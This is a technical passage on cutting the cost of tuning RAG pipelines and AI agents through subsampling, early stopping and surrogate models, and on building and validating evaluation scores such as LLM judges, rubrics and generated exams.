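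A filter based on token recall would have eliminated the candidate the judge scored highest. Token recall doesn't penalise extra words, so it tends to favour long answers, while the judge's score also reflects content that shouldn't be in the answer.

Other overlap scores may do better. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (2026) reports that METEOR, an old metric widely considered obsolete, correlates surprisingly well with human ratings of RAG answers. This may be partly because METEOR penalizes superfluous words as well as missing ones. In the same experiment, metrics that did not use the reference answer correlated only weakly with the ratings.

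### Use fewer questions

Halving the number of questions halves the cost of generation and judging. Orbach and colleagues cut much more from their two largest datasets, keeping 100 of the 1,000 development questions, the documents with the answers, and nine other documents for each answer document. This reduced the cost of inference by a factor of 10. The cost of indexing fell by a factor of 4 on BioASQ, the biomedical dataset, and by a factor of 178 on ClapNQ, the Wikipedia dataset with the printing-press question.

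On BioASQ, the smaller sample barely changed how well the chosen pipelines did on held-out questions. On ClapNQ, TPE and random search chose worse pipelines with the smaller sample. The greedy search that starts with the generator did only moderately worse when the LLM judge did the scoring.

On ClapNQ, removing documents may have done more harm than removing questions. The sample kept about 1,000 of 178,890 passages, which removed most of the similar but wrong passages that a weak embedding model might retrieve. The choice of embedding model also matters more on ClapNQ than on the other datasets. Orbach and colleagues cut questions and documents together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It is safer to sample only the questions and keep the whole collection, unless indexing is the main reason the search takes too much compute.

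A question that every configuration gets right, or every one gets wrong, can't help to rank them. In the theory of test design, if a share *p* of candidates answer a question correctly, the information it provides is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%. Ndzomga applied this to agent benchmarks with a rule that keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on seven benchmarks.

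The table compares these mid-range tasks with random subsets of the same size. The figures are rank correlations with the full benchmark, where 1 means the same order of agents and 0 means no relation:

| Benchmark | Tasks kept | Mid-range | Random, average | Random, worst draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 39 of 89 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 20 of 50 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
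| CORE-Bench Hard | 14 of 45 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web | 86 of 300 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Random subsets do well on average, but a search normally draws only one, and an unlucky draw can rank the agents badly. Keeping only the hardest tasks was even worse, with an average correlation of 0.64, because most agents fail all of them.

The rule needs some full runs first to identify the tasks of medium difficulty, and Ndzomga suggests five to ten. A 30-trial search on the short version of SWE-bench Verified could run its first ten trials on all 50 tasks, at $163 per trial, and the other 20 on just the 21 medium-difficulty tasks, at about $68 per trial. The search would cost about $3,000 instead of $4,890. The rule fails when few tasks are of medium difficulty, as on SciCode, where only four of 65 are.

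Other recent work also finds that small subsets can be enough:

- *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) offers a fixed subset of 40 tasks that needs 17% of the runs of a full evaluation. Random subsets of that size ranked about 94% of pairs correctly, so choosing the tasks carefully added little to the ranking, though it made the scores themselves more accurate.
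- *MINCE* (2026) works out how many questions to keep and doesn't try to choose the best ones. It cut four LLM benchmarks by 54% to 89%, and scores moved by at most 2.62 points.

These results are probably too optimistic for a search. A leaderboard contains very good and very bad systems, which are easy to tell apart with a few questions. The leading configurations in a search are often within two or three points of each other, so a drift of 2.62 points could easily change the winner.

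### Stop bad trials early

A trial that starts very badly doesn't need to finish. Successive halving drops configurations at fixed points, while the Pareto-Pruner in syftr keeps checking whether a pipeline still has a reasonable chance of reaching the frontier of accuracy and cost. Conway and colleagues have it compute an optimistic estimate of both:

$$\left(c - z\,\frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{L}},\;\; a + z\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{N}}\right)$$

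*c* is the 80th percentile of the cost per question so far, σ_c is the standard deviation of the costs, and *a* is the accuracy so far. *N* is the number of questions tried, and *L* is the number that ran without an error. With *z* at 1.645, each estimate is the favourable end of a 90% confidence interval. The program stops the trial if this point falls below the frontier, which means some known pipeline is both cheaper and more accurate than even the optimistic estimate.

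Suppose a pipeline has tried 20 of 200 questions and got eight right, at a cost of 1.0 cent each with a standard deviation of 0.4 cents. The optimistic cost is 1.0 − 1.645 × 0.4/√20, or 0.85 cents. The optimistic accuracy is 0.40 + 1.645 × √(0.4 × 0.6/20), or 58%. If the frontier already has a pipeline that scores 65% at 0.8 cents, the trial ends and saves 180 questions. With ten right answers instead of eight, the optimistic accuracy would be 68% and the trial would continue. (Conway and colleagues fit a log-normal curve to the costs, because a few questions cost far more than the rest, but the principle is the same.)

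The pruner was tested on company filings, with 49 questions per trial, and on HotpotQA, with 200. In both tests, pruning lowered the cost of completing the same number of trials. On HotpotQA, a 300-trial search with pruning cost only a fraction of what it cost without.

The accuracy formula breaks down at the extremes. If the first three answers are all wrong, *a* is 0, so the square root and the optimistic accuracy are also 0. The rule would then drop the pipeline, although one with a true accuracy of 70% gets its first three questions wrong 2.7% of the time. Requiring at least 15 or 20 questions before the first check largely avoids this. Another standard solution is the Wilson interval, which would put the upper limit at 47% after three wrong answers. Frequent checks also raise the risk of dropping a good pipeline, because it has to pass every one.

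Early stopping conflicts with running questions in parallel. If all 100 one-hour tasks start together, nothing is left to cancel by the time the first results arrive. Running them in batches of 25 allows a trial to stop after the first batch, but a full trial then takes four hours instead of one. For long tasks, individual runs can also be stopped early. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts the outcome while an agent is still working, from signals such as the reference answer and records of other agents' attempts.

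### Score retrieval alone

Scoring only the retrieved passages means running neither the generator nor the judge, so it saves the most when the generator is a large commercial model. In one of Chen and Chen's searches, these trials cost half as much as full trials and took up about 17% of the budget. In that search, even small improvements in retrieval came with better answers.

The link is much weaker in other studies. One reason is that retrieved text doesn't always reach the LLM. Bala gave a small LLM only 160 tokens of evidence per question, so the pipeline had to choose which parts of the retrieved articles to include. Even when the top five results contained every article needed, 27% of the prompts lost the answer. The LLM's reply matched the reference exactly for 50% of the prompts that kept the answer, compared with 11% of those that lost it. A few of the 27% did contain the answer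 in other words, and a normal prompt of several thousand tokens would lose the answer far less often.

Across all questions, answer quality had a correlation of 0.31 with the share of necessary articles retrieved and 0.50 with whether the final prompt contained the reference answer. The second measure takes no more computation than the first, since a program only has to search the prompt for the answer, so it is a better proxy when answers are short.

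Correlations across individual questions can understate how well an average score ranks whole configurations, because averaging removes much of the noise. But Bala also found that on 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset whose questions need several articles, one way of filling the prompt raised the average share of necessary articles in it by 5.4 points without improving the answers. The extra articles mostly didn't contain the answer.

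Irrelevant text can also mislead the LLM. *DOTRAG* (2026) describes three tests in which one method had the highest retrieval recall, yet the LLM's answers contained only 67%, 64% and 37% of the correct items. Most retrieval metrics treat all irrelevant passages alike, although some are harmless and others look like an answer. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a metric that subtracts points for distracting passages. Its rank correlation with answer accuracy was 36%, or ten points, higher than nDCG's, which implies a rise from about 0.28 to a still low 0.38.

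"Recall" can also mean the share of a question's nearest neighbours that a vector database finds. Fast databases find most of them but not all. This kind of recall matters even less for answers. In *ANN Search* (2026), lowering it from 100% to 40% hardly changed answer quality on three datasets, so an automated search may gain nothing by using a slower database to raise it.

Retrieval scores are therefore most useful for discarding retrievers that clearly fail. Several of the better retrievers should go on to full trials, as in Chen and Chen's cycles. Testing the generator and its prompt always requires generating actual answers.

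### Predict scores with a surrogate model

Orlova and colleagues ran 648 configurations on 50 chemistry questions in each of three areas: a class of antibiotics, metal complexes, and nanozymes (nanoparticles that act like enzymes). Each configuration took about 30 minutes per area, for a total of 324 compute-hours per area. They used the results to train surrogate models, which were ensembles of decision trees that predicted six metrics from the settings alone.

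They measured the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. Within each area, R² was at least 0.84 for every metric on the random fifth of configurations held out of training.

Testing on a random fifth of the configurations is easy, because nearly all of them have close neighbours in the training data. Orlova and colleagues also tried withholding every configuration with a particular value of one setting. The surrogates still did fairly well on an unseen chunk size, with an R² of at least 0.73. On an unseen number of chunks from the embedding search, R² for predicting how high the right paper ranks fell as low as −7.02. These surrogates can fill gaps in a grid, but they can't reliably predict results at a new retrieval depth.

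Transfer to a different area was just as uneven:

| Trained on | Tested on | Finding the right paper | Facts in the answer | BERTScore (similarity to the reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal complexes | Nanozymes | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| Antibiotics | Metal complexes | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Nanozymes | Metal complexes | 0.88 | 0.76 | −0.05 |
| Nanozymes | Antibiotics | 0.57 | 0.61 | −1.69 |

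For some pairs of areas, adding about 65 real runs from the new area (32.5 compute-hours) raised R² above 0.8 on all six metrics.

A surrogate with a negative R² can still be useful for a search. Suppose three configurations score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the surrogate predicts 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. R² is −5, but the surrogate ranks the configurations correctly, so the search would pick the best one. Predictions can all be off by a similar amount when a new subject is harder, because all the scores drop together.

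Once trained, Orlova and colleagues' surrogate took about 0.03 seconds per prediction, so they could search 61,152 configurations. For antibiotics, though, the four configurations they chose this way hardly improved on the best ones in the original grid. The share of correct facts rose by 0.001 or 0.002, and the score for finding the right paper changed by between −0.029 and +0.014.

They also simulated a search that started with scores for 148 configurations. Another 500 had not been scored, and ten of these were better than the best of the 148. With ten further runs, the surrogate found a better configuration every time in all three areas, while random search succeeded in 10% to 30% of attempts. TPE would have been a stronger baseline, since it could also have learned from the 148 scores.

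Those 148 runs would take 74 compute-hours, so a separate surrogate makes little sense for a single search of 30 trials. It suits a team that has hundreds of old results or repeatedly tunes similar pipelines. Ideally, the surrogate should also estimate its own uncertainty. The workflow search by Lu and colleagues runs a few real workflows whenever the surrogate is too uncertain about a partial one.

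### Test a shortcut with a rank correlation

Smaller question sets, early stopping, retrieval scores and surrogates all rely on the assumption that the proxy score ranks configurations as the full score would, even if the two scores differ. Ndzomga found that small task sets often predicted agents' exact scores poorly but still ranked the agents well.

A user can test this by scoring a few configurations both ways and comparing the two rankings. Kendall's τ counts pairs:

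$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where *n* is the number of configurations, *C* is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, and *D* is the number they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.80 means 90%. Spearman's ρ, the measure in the table of task subsets above, uses the difference *d* between each configuration's two ranks:

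$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here is an invented example with eight configurations:

| Configuration | Full score, 400 questions | Cheap score, 40 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 72.5% |
| B | 76% | 75% |
| C | 74% | 77.5% |
| D | 71% | 80% |
| E | 66% | 65% |
| F | 60% | 60% |
| G | 55% | 52.5% |
| H | 48% | 45% |

Of the 28 pairs, 22 are in the right order, so τ is 0.57. Spearman's ρ is 0.76, just above the 0.75 threshold at which Ndzomga would choose a new set of tasks. Yet the cheap score puts the top four in reverse order, so a search that relied on it would return D, which is seven points worse than A. The correlation is high only because the cheap score ranks the bad configurations correctly.

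This score is still useful as a filter. Its top four includes all of the true top four, so the search can discard the rest and score those four in full. Checking the order of the leaders separately, as well as the overall correlation, shows whether the full scoring is necessary.

Eight configurations are about the minimum. Even if the two scores were unrelated, τ would typically differ from zero by about 0.29 with eight configurations and about 0.41 with five. The eight should be a random sample of the search space, because a set of only excellent and terrible configurations makes any shortcut look good.

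The test needs few extra runs if the search begins with eight full random trials. Their outputs are enough to calculate a retrieval score, a word-overlap score or the score on any subset of the questions. When testing a subset, the user should calculate the full score from the other questions, as in the table, because shared questions inflate the correlation. The user should repeat the test when adding a new model to the search, since a shortcut that ranks three old generators correctly may misrank a fourth.

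For the one-hour agent priced earlier, eight full trials on 100 tasks cost about $2,600. If the test goes well, the other 22 trials can use 40 tasks each, for about $2,900, and running the remaining 60 tasks for four finalists adds at most $800. The total is about $6,300 instead of $9,780, and each finalist has been scored on all 100 tasks.

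## Building a score when no metric exists

All of these savings assume that a full score already exists. For a support assistant or a report writer there is usually none, so the team has to build one before it can search. Take a broadband company that wants to tune its support assistant. The work goes in this order:

1. Read outputs. Someone who knows the job reads 50 to 100 answers from several quite different configurations. Answers from a single configuration aren't enough, because the search will try others that fail in other ways.
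2. Name the failures. Each bad answer gets a short note, and similar notes become a category, such as invented refund deadlines or no next step for the customer.
3. Write criteria. Each category becomes a question that two people would answer the same way. "Is the answer helpful?" is too vague. "Does every date and amount in the answer appear in the refund policy?" is specific enough.
4. Choose a scorer for each criterion. A short program can check whether the answer links to the right form. Deciding whether it deals with the customer's problem takes an LLM judge.
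5. Check the scorer against people. They grade a sample by hand, without seeing the automatic scores, and the team compares the two before running any trial.

The team also has to decide how the criteria combine. An answer might fail outright if it invents a deadline, but lose a quarter of the marks if it leaves out the next step. If the team decides this after the search, it will be tempted to choose weights that suit its favourite configuration.

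The machine-learning engineer Hamel Husain, quoted in Willison (2025), says error analysis and evaluation took 60% to 80% of development time on past projects. He tells teams to expect to spend more effort understanding failures than building automated checks.

The criteria also depend on how the output will be used. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, recommend looking at the whole workflow, including whether a person will revise the output. If a support worker edits every reply before sending it, editing time may be a better measure than the draft's tone.

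### What the ready-made scores measure

Word-overlap metrics compare the answer with a reference. Token recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. Precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose the reference is "Johannes Gutenberg". A correct 20-word sentence that contains both names has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. The answer "Johannes Fust, not Gutenberg" is wrong, but its recall is also 1 and its F1 is 0.67. ROUGE and BLEU, two older word-overlap metrics, also consider word order or short phrases, but they don't measure whether a statement is true.

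Embedding similarity compares the two texts by meaning, so a paraphrase scores well. But it is poor at detecting small differences that matter a lot. For example, "Your refund takes 5 days" and "Your refund takes 50 days" have nearly the same embedding.

Both kinds of metric need a reference answer. Ragas, a widely used library for evaluating RAG systems, also offers metrics that can do without one, because an LLM does the checking. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the answer that the retrieved passages support. For answer relevance, the LLM writes questions that the answer would fit, and the metric measures how similar they are to the user's question. Context precision, the metric that AutoRAG used for retrieval, is

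$$\text{context precision} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_k\, v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k}$$

where *K* is the number of retrieved passages, *v*ₖ is 1 if the LLM labels the passage at rank *k* relevant and 0 if not, and *P*ₖ is the share of the top *k* passages that are relevant.

A wrong answer can get full marks for faithfulness, answer relevance and context relevance. If the retriever finds an outdated refund policy and the LLM repeats it accurately, the answer is faithful and relevant, and the passage looks relevant too. These metrics are good for locating a fault inside a pipeline, but they are a weak basis for choosing the best pipeline.

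An LLM judge with a rubric can apply any criteria the team wrote in step 3, with or without a reference answer. It is the most flexible of these scorers and needs the most checking.

### The choice of metric decides the winner

Token recall and the LLM judge disagreed about the best generator for questions about AI papers. Orbach and colleagues found the same on the biomedical questions, where these are the averages over all configurations with each generator:

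| Generator | Token recall | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The order reverses completely. The best configuration on each dataset also changes with the metric. It always used Llama when scored by the judge, and Granite or Mistral when scored by token recall. A perfect optimiser would therefore return a different pipeline depending on the metric, which many users choose by accepting a library's default.

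This again happens because only the judge penalises extra text. The better metric depends on the reader. A researcher collecting every known side effect of a drug may prefer the long answers, while a customer on a phone will not.

A team can check for this problem with little effort by scoring the saved outputs of its first few trials with two different metrics. If the winners differ, the team can read the 20 questions on which the metrics disagree most. This usually shows which metric is closer to what users want, or that neither is close enough.

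### How far judges agree with people

Raw agreement is a misleading way to check a judge. Suppose people pass 80 of 100 answers. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 80% of the time and is useless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judge that passes everything has a κ of 0. If another judge also passes 80 answers and agrees with the people on 85 of the 100, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, and κ is 0.53.

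Conway and colleagues ran such a check before using a judge in syftr. They took 447 answers from three question sets, written by an LLM without retrieval, a basic RAG pipeline and an agent. They graded each answer from 1 to 5 themselves, with 4 or more as a pass, and then tried ten judge set-ups on the same answers. These are the five that used the standard prompt:

| Judge | Correlation with human grades | κ | Accuracy minus human-graded accuracy | Spread of that difference |
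|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.90 | 0.44 | −3 points | 5 points |
| Gemini Pro | 0.76 | 0.20 | +9 points | 8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.86 | 0.29 | −5 points | 6 points |
| One of the three at random | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0 points | 4 points |
| Majority of the three | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0 points | 5 points |

(The description of the study names o3-mini where the results list Gemini Pro.)

The correlation is 0.90 but κ is 0.44, probably because plain kappa counts scores of 4 and 5 for the same item as complete disagreement, even though both are passes, while correlation hardly penalises the difference. For a search that counts passes, the most useful figure would be the κ of the pass-or-fail decisions.

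Conway and colleagues chose the random judge because it exposes the search to different judges at low cost. Its average error is zero only because two strict judges and a lenient one happen to cancel out. The spread of the error matters more than the average, since a constant error wouldn't change the ranking. If a judge's error varies by 4 to 8 points between groups of answers, it can easily reverse the order of two pipelines that are three points apart, though with about 50 answers per pipeline and question set, some of that spread is chance. The graders also built the tool, so an independent check would be stronger evidence.

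The largest recent audit, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), ran 21 judges from nine companies on three benchmarks, for about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people compared pairs of chatbot answers, the judges agreed with people about 85% of the time but had a κ of only about 0.48. Chance agreement can't explain all of this gap, although the paper attributes the gap to it. With three equally common verdicts (A, B or a tie), 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.78. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, while the κ apparently includes them. A κ of 0.48 would then correspond to agreement on about 65% of all pairs. On RewardBench, where one answer is always better, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the labels 94% of the time and had a κ of 0.88. So these judges may be much better at spotting a clear winner than at recognising that two answers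 are equally good. In a search, that could turn a tie between two configurations into an apparent win.

Three other results of the audit bear on the choice of a judge:

- Consistency is no proof of quality. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, with a reliability of 0.992, the highest in the study. It also had the worst position bias, choosing the answer in its preferred position about 69% of the time instead of 50%.
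- Longer answers had hardly any advantage. The correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, though only with one prompt and one way of measuring it.
- A good judge for one task can be bad for another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, which is about preference, and twentieth on JudgeBench, which is about objective correctness.

Position bias arises only when a judge compares answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) avoids it by scoring each answer in its own prompt, as most searches over RAG pipelines do. When a judge compares pairs, the usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders.

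Self-preference is harder to avoid. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites research in which judges favoured their own output, and later work that traced this to how familiar a text is to the judge. In a search that includes the choice of generator, this could unfairly favour models from the judge's family. But *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how well AI agents investigate a hacked computer system, used three judges and found that none scored its own family noticeably higher.

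In the same benchmark, a security expert agreed closely with the judges after grading a sample covering 60 checkpoints with their rubric and without seeing their scores. The weighted κ was 0.94, and for 98% of the checkpoints the scores differed by at most one point. Weighted κ counts near misses as partial agreement, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.44 above. It probably helped that checkpoints in an investigation are fairly concrete. Business judgment is less concrete, and in *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst, even though it correlated better with the human graders than they did with each other. Such a judge still picks the best candidate if accuracy is the only objective. But it exaggerates gains, so a search that trades accuracy against cost may choose a candidate whose real gains don't justify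 its cost.

The human grades need checking too. A common method pools several people's grades into one label and compares the judge with that label. According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which tested judges on descriptions of code, this method often makes a judge appear to match or surpass people when the graders disagree. A better check looks separately at the answers on which all the graders agreed. If the judge gets those wrong, it has made a real mistake, but disagreement among the graders may mean that the criterion is unclear. A judge that is good but slightly off may still be usable, since a few human grades can correct its average.

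### One rubric or an elaborate prompt

In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested whether more elaborate prompts make LLMs better judges. They used five LLMs to grade four sets of outputs that experts had already graded: school essays, replies to harmful requests, answers about laboratory biology, and agents' attempts to order DNA online.

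The simplest method put the experts' rubric and the answer into one prompt. The alternatives split the rubric into separate criteria, had an LLM rewrite it in more detail, or tuned the prompt with DSPy's MIPROv2. The figures are GPT-4.1's average distance from the experts' grade, as a percentage of the scale (lower is better):

| Outputs | One rubric | Split into criteria | Rewritten by an LLM | Tuned with DSPy |
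|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| Replies to harmful requests | 9.8 | 23.5 | 43.6 | 46.9 |
| Biology answers | 12.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| DNA orders | 3.8 | 8.6 | 13.3 | 18.8 |

The single rubric was best or nearly best everywhere. The report's headline gain of 9 to 25 points is relative to weaker baseline models, not to the other methods. Some of the elaborate prompts seem to have failed completely. With the tuned prompt for DNA orders, four of the five LLMs had exactly the same error, 18.8%, which suggests that they were giving every attempt the same grade. Average error can hide this failure, because if most attempts deserve similar grades, a judge that can't tell them apart can still have a fairly low error. A search can't use such a judge to find better attempts.

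The DSPy result is narrower than the report's title suggests. To save expert time, Dev and colleagues tuned the prompts on answers that one LLM wrote to deserve a certain grade, another LLM confirmed, and an expert quickly reviewed. They think the prompts overfitted to these artificial examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about tuning a judge on real outputs with real grades.

Splitting the rubric helped smaller models on the biology answers, where a question could have up to 22 points to check. Grading one point at a time reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3% to 15.5%. All five models are now old, and newer small models may not need this help.

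Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 using the single rubric with non-experts, three for the essays and three for the biology. The model was closer to the experts by 3 points on the essays and about as close as the non-experts on the biology, at less than a thousandth of the cost. For a team that can't afford experts, a judge with the experts' rubric may be no worse than hiring untrained graders, though someone still has to write that rubric.

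### Generating an exam from the documents

A score also needs questions. When a company has documents but no record of what people ask, an LLM can write an exam from the documents. Strand and colleagues do this once, before the search, so that every configuration faces the same questions:

1. The program picks a chunk of text and gathers related chunks from the same document and from others. It finds the others by looking for rare words that they share with the first.
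2. An LLM writes questions from this group. For each one it copies out the answer spans, the exact pieces of text that contain the evidence. These later show whether retrieval found what it needed.
3. Simple filters remove faulty questions, such as those that mention "the document" or cite the same span twice.
4. A sufficiency check tests every question that is supposed to need several spans. An LLM sees all the spans together and returns the smallest set that supports the answer. If that set is smaller than intended, the question is out.
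5. Four very different configurations take the exam. The program drops the questions that all four get right, prefers those that only one or a few get right, and keeps a small share that none do.

Suppose the question is how many more patients one trial enrolled than another, and the spans are "enrolled 412 patients" and "a cohort of 365". Both spans are needed to get the answer, 47. If one of them also included the fact that its trial was 47 patients larger, that span would be enough and the question would fail the sufficiency check. Strand and colleagues show the LLM all the spans at once because an LLM that sees only one span with the question can often guess the rest, and would then wrongly call that span sufficient.

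Removing the easy questions in the last step makes the exam better at separating configurations, but its scores become a worse predictor of how well any of them will serve users. The full system's 77% accuracy on medical documents was measured on such an exam, which the search had also used to choose its pipelines. The score is evidence about which search method was better, but it doesn't predict how many real questions the pipeline would get right.

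Whether generated questions can be used to pick the right configuration depends on what the search varies. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) ranked pipelines on LLM-written questions and on human-written ones, using four document collections. For four retrieval set-ups, the two rankings mostly agreed, with Kendall's τ averaging 0.84 for BLEU and 0.67 for ROUGE or embedding similarity. A τ of 0.67 is equivalent to five of the six pairs being in the same order. For context precision, the average was only 0.08. The top passage was usually enough to answer the generated questions, so even a pipeline that retrieved a single chunk scored well on them, while most of the human questions needed more.

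For five generators, the rankings often disagreed and were sometimes reversed. van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the style of the generated answers may favour certain models. GPT-4o, one of the candidates, also generated the exam. Four or five systems are too few for firm conclusions, but the disagreement is a problem because the choice of generator mattered most in the full grid of 162 configurations. A generated exam is therefore more trustworthy for tuning chunk sizes and retrieval depth than for choosing the LLM.

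Real users also ask different questions. Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, built a chatbot for a university faculty in Warsaw and compared 1,851 generated questions with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and covered 165 sources. The students' averaged 6.8 words, with examples such as "Session end date?", and those that had a source at all needed only 53. The table shows how often the right source was among the top five results:

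| Retriever | Generated questions | Students' questions | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, embeddings | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 s |
| Qdrant, embeddings | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 s |
| Qdrant, embeddings and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 s |

A search on the generated exam would have chosen the slowest retriever, which did no better than the fastest on the students' questions. Keyword matching helped with long questions full of specific terms but not with short ones. None of the three retrievers beat a fixed list of the five most requested pages, which would also have scored 54.5% if shown for every question.

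These percentages cover only 165 of the students' questions. The other 157, or 49%, had no single page with the answer, because they depended on live data or the student's own situation, or were too vague. A generated exam has no such questions, since each one comes from a document that answers it. The exam therefore can't show whether a pipeline admits that it doesn't know or invents an answer, and for many companies invented answers are the failure that matters most.

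Kucia and Gawlik recommend using both real and LLM-written questions. Even 50 real ones, collected with a short survey like theirs, would show the difference in length and how many have no answer in the documents. The team can then have the LLM write shorter questions and add some that the pipeline should decline to answer.

### Metrics learned from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Some teams have no written criteria but do have ratings from users. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns fewer than 100 such ratings into an automatic score. An LLM writes 17 candidate metrics for the task, including single criteria, full rubrics and judges tuned on the rated examples. AutoMetrics adds these to a library of 48 published metrics and picks the ones whose descriptions fit the task. It then runs the chosen metrics on the rated outputs and combines them according to how well they match the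 ratings.

The combination uses partial least squares, a regression method that works even with more metrics than ratings. With every metric on the same scale, the weights in its simplest form are

$$w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j r_j^2}}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the correlation between metric *i* and the ratings. Two metrics with correlations of 0.4 and 0.3 get weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The program keeps the metrics with the largest weights (five in the published examples), and fits the weights again. The method is robust because it estimates so little from the ratings, but it doesn't correct for overlap. If two of the five metrics both measure length in disguise, length counts twice.

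These are the rank correlations (Kendall's τ) with human ratings on new outputs, for a plain judge and for the learned metric, each with two different LLMs:

| Task | Plain judge, Qwen3 32B | Learned, Qwen3 32B | Plain judge, GPT-4o mini | Learned, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Product descriptions | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
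| Code suggestions | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Travel plans | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The learned metric beat the plain judge in nine of ten cases. In the tenth it was useless, and the travel data had only 72 rated plans, so a team with that few ratings can't rely on the average result. Even the successes are modest. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.32 means the metric orders 66% of pairs correctly, compared with 64% or 65% for the plain judge. That is weak for grading single answers, but more useful for comparing configurations when scores are averaged over many questions.

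Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also reflect only the configuration that was running when users gave them, and regression cannot correct for this. If that configuration never produced a false refund deadline, no user complained about one, so the learned metric may give no weight to that error even if the next configuration makes it constantly.

Ryan and colleagues use two further tests that work for any automatic score and need no human grades. Sensitivity is the share of outputs whose score drops after an LLM deliberately makes them worse. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score after a harmless edit, such as a paraphrase. A score needs both, since one that never changes has perfect stability and no sensitivity. The broadband company could replace a correct deadline with a wrong one in 30 good answers and count how many lose marks.

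### When a rough score is good enough

People disagree about how much of this work a team should do before it starts using a score. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argues for starting early. In *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too*, a letter in The Batch (April 2025), Ng observes that teams put off automatic evaluation because they see it as a huge investment, and keep reading dozens of outputs after every change. Ng would start with perhaps five examples and a partial measure. For an assistant that has to issue a refund and explain it, the first version could check only the refund. The team would then improve the evaluation alongside the system.

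Husain's *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, on hamel.dev, instead calls generic metrics "worse than useless" because they give teams a false sense of progress. It describes teams that celebrated a 10% rise in a "helpfulness score" while their users still struggled with basic tasks.

Husain and Ng disagree less than they seem to. Husain objects to off-the-shelf scores that nobody has compared with users' real problems, while Ng's rough measures come from the task itself, and Ng expects people to keep reading outputs alongside them. Under Ng's test for these measures, system A should score much higher than system B if a skilled person finds it much better, and their scores should be close if the person finds them about equal. When a pair of systems breaks this rule, the team should fix the evaluation.

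Five examples and a crude check are enough for a developer who is comparing two versions and reading both, but not for a search that makes hundreds of comparisons with nobody reading the outputs. Suppose 30 configurations all give good answers 60% of the time. On five questions, there is a 91% chance that at least one of them gets full marks, and the search will return it as the winner even though it is no better than the others. A partial measure is also risky, because the search will favour configurations that score well even if they do badly on whatever the measure leaves out.

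A team can use Ng's test to decide when to move from the first of these uses to the second. The team runs four or five very different configurations on the same questions, has a skilled person rank them without seeing the scores, and starts the search only if the scores give roughly the same order. Otherwise, it improves the rubric and regrades the saved outputs.

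## Searching when people must grade the outputs

If a team has no automatic score that it trusts, people have to read the answers. Thirty trials on 100 questions produce 3,000 answers. At two minutes each, grading them takes 100 hours, or 200 if a second person also grades every answer.

Two minutes per answer is also optimistic. The non-experts who graded for Dev and colleagues spent about five hours on 47 school essays and four hours on 48 biology answers, or roughly 6.4 and 5 minutes each. At the essay graders' pace and their rate of $60 an hour, 3,000 answers would take 319 hours and cost about $19,000. GPT-4.1 graded 47 essays in ten seconds for 19 cents. At that rate, the whole search would cost about $12.

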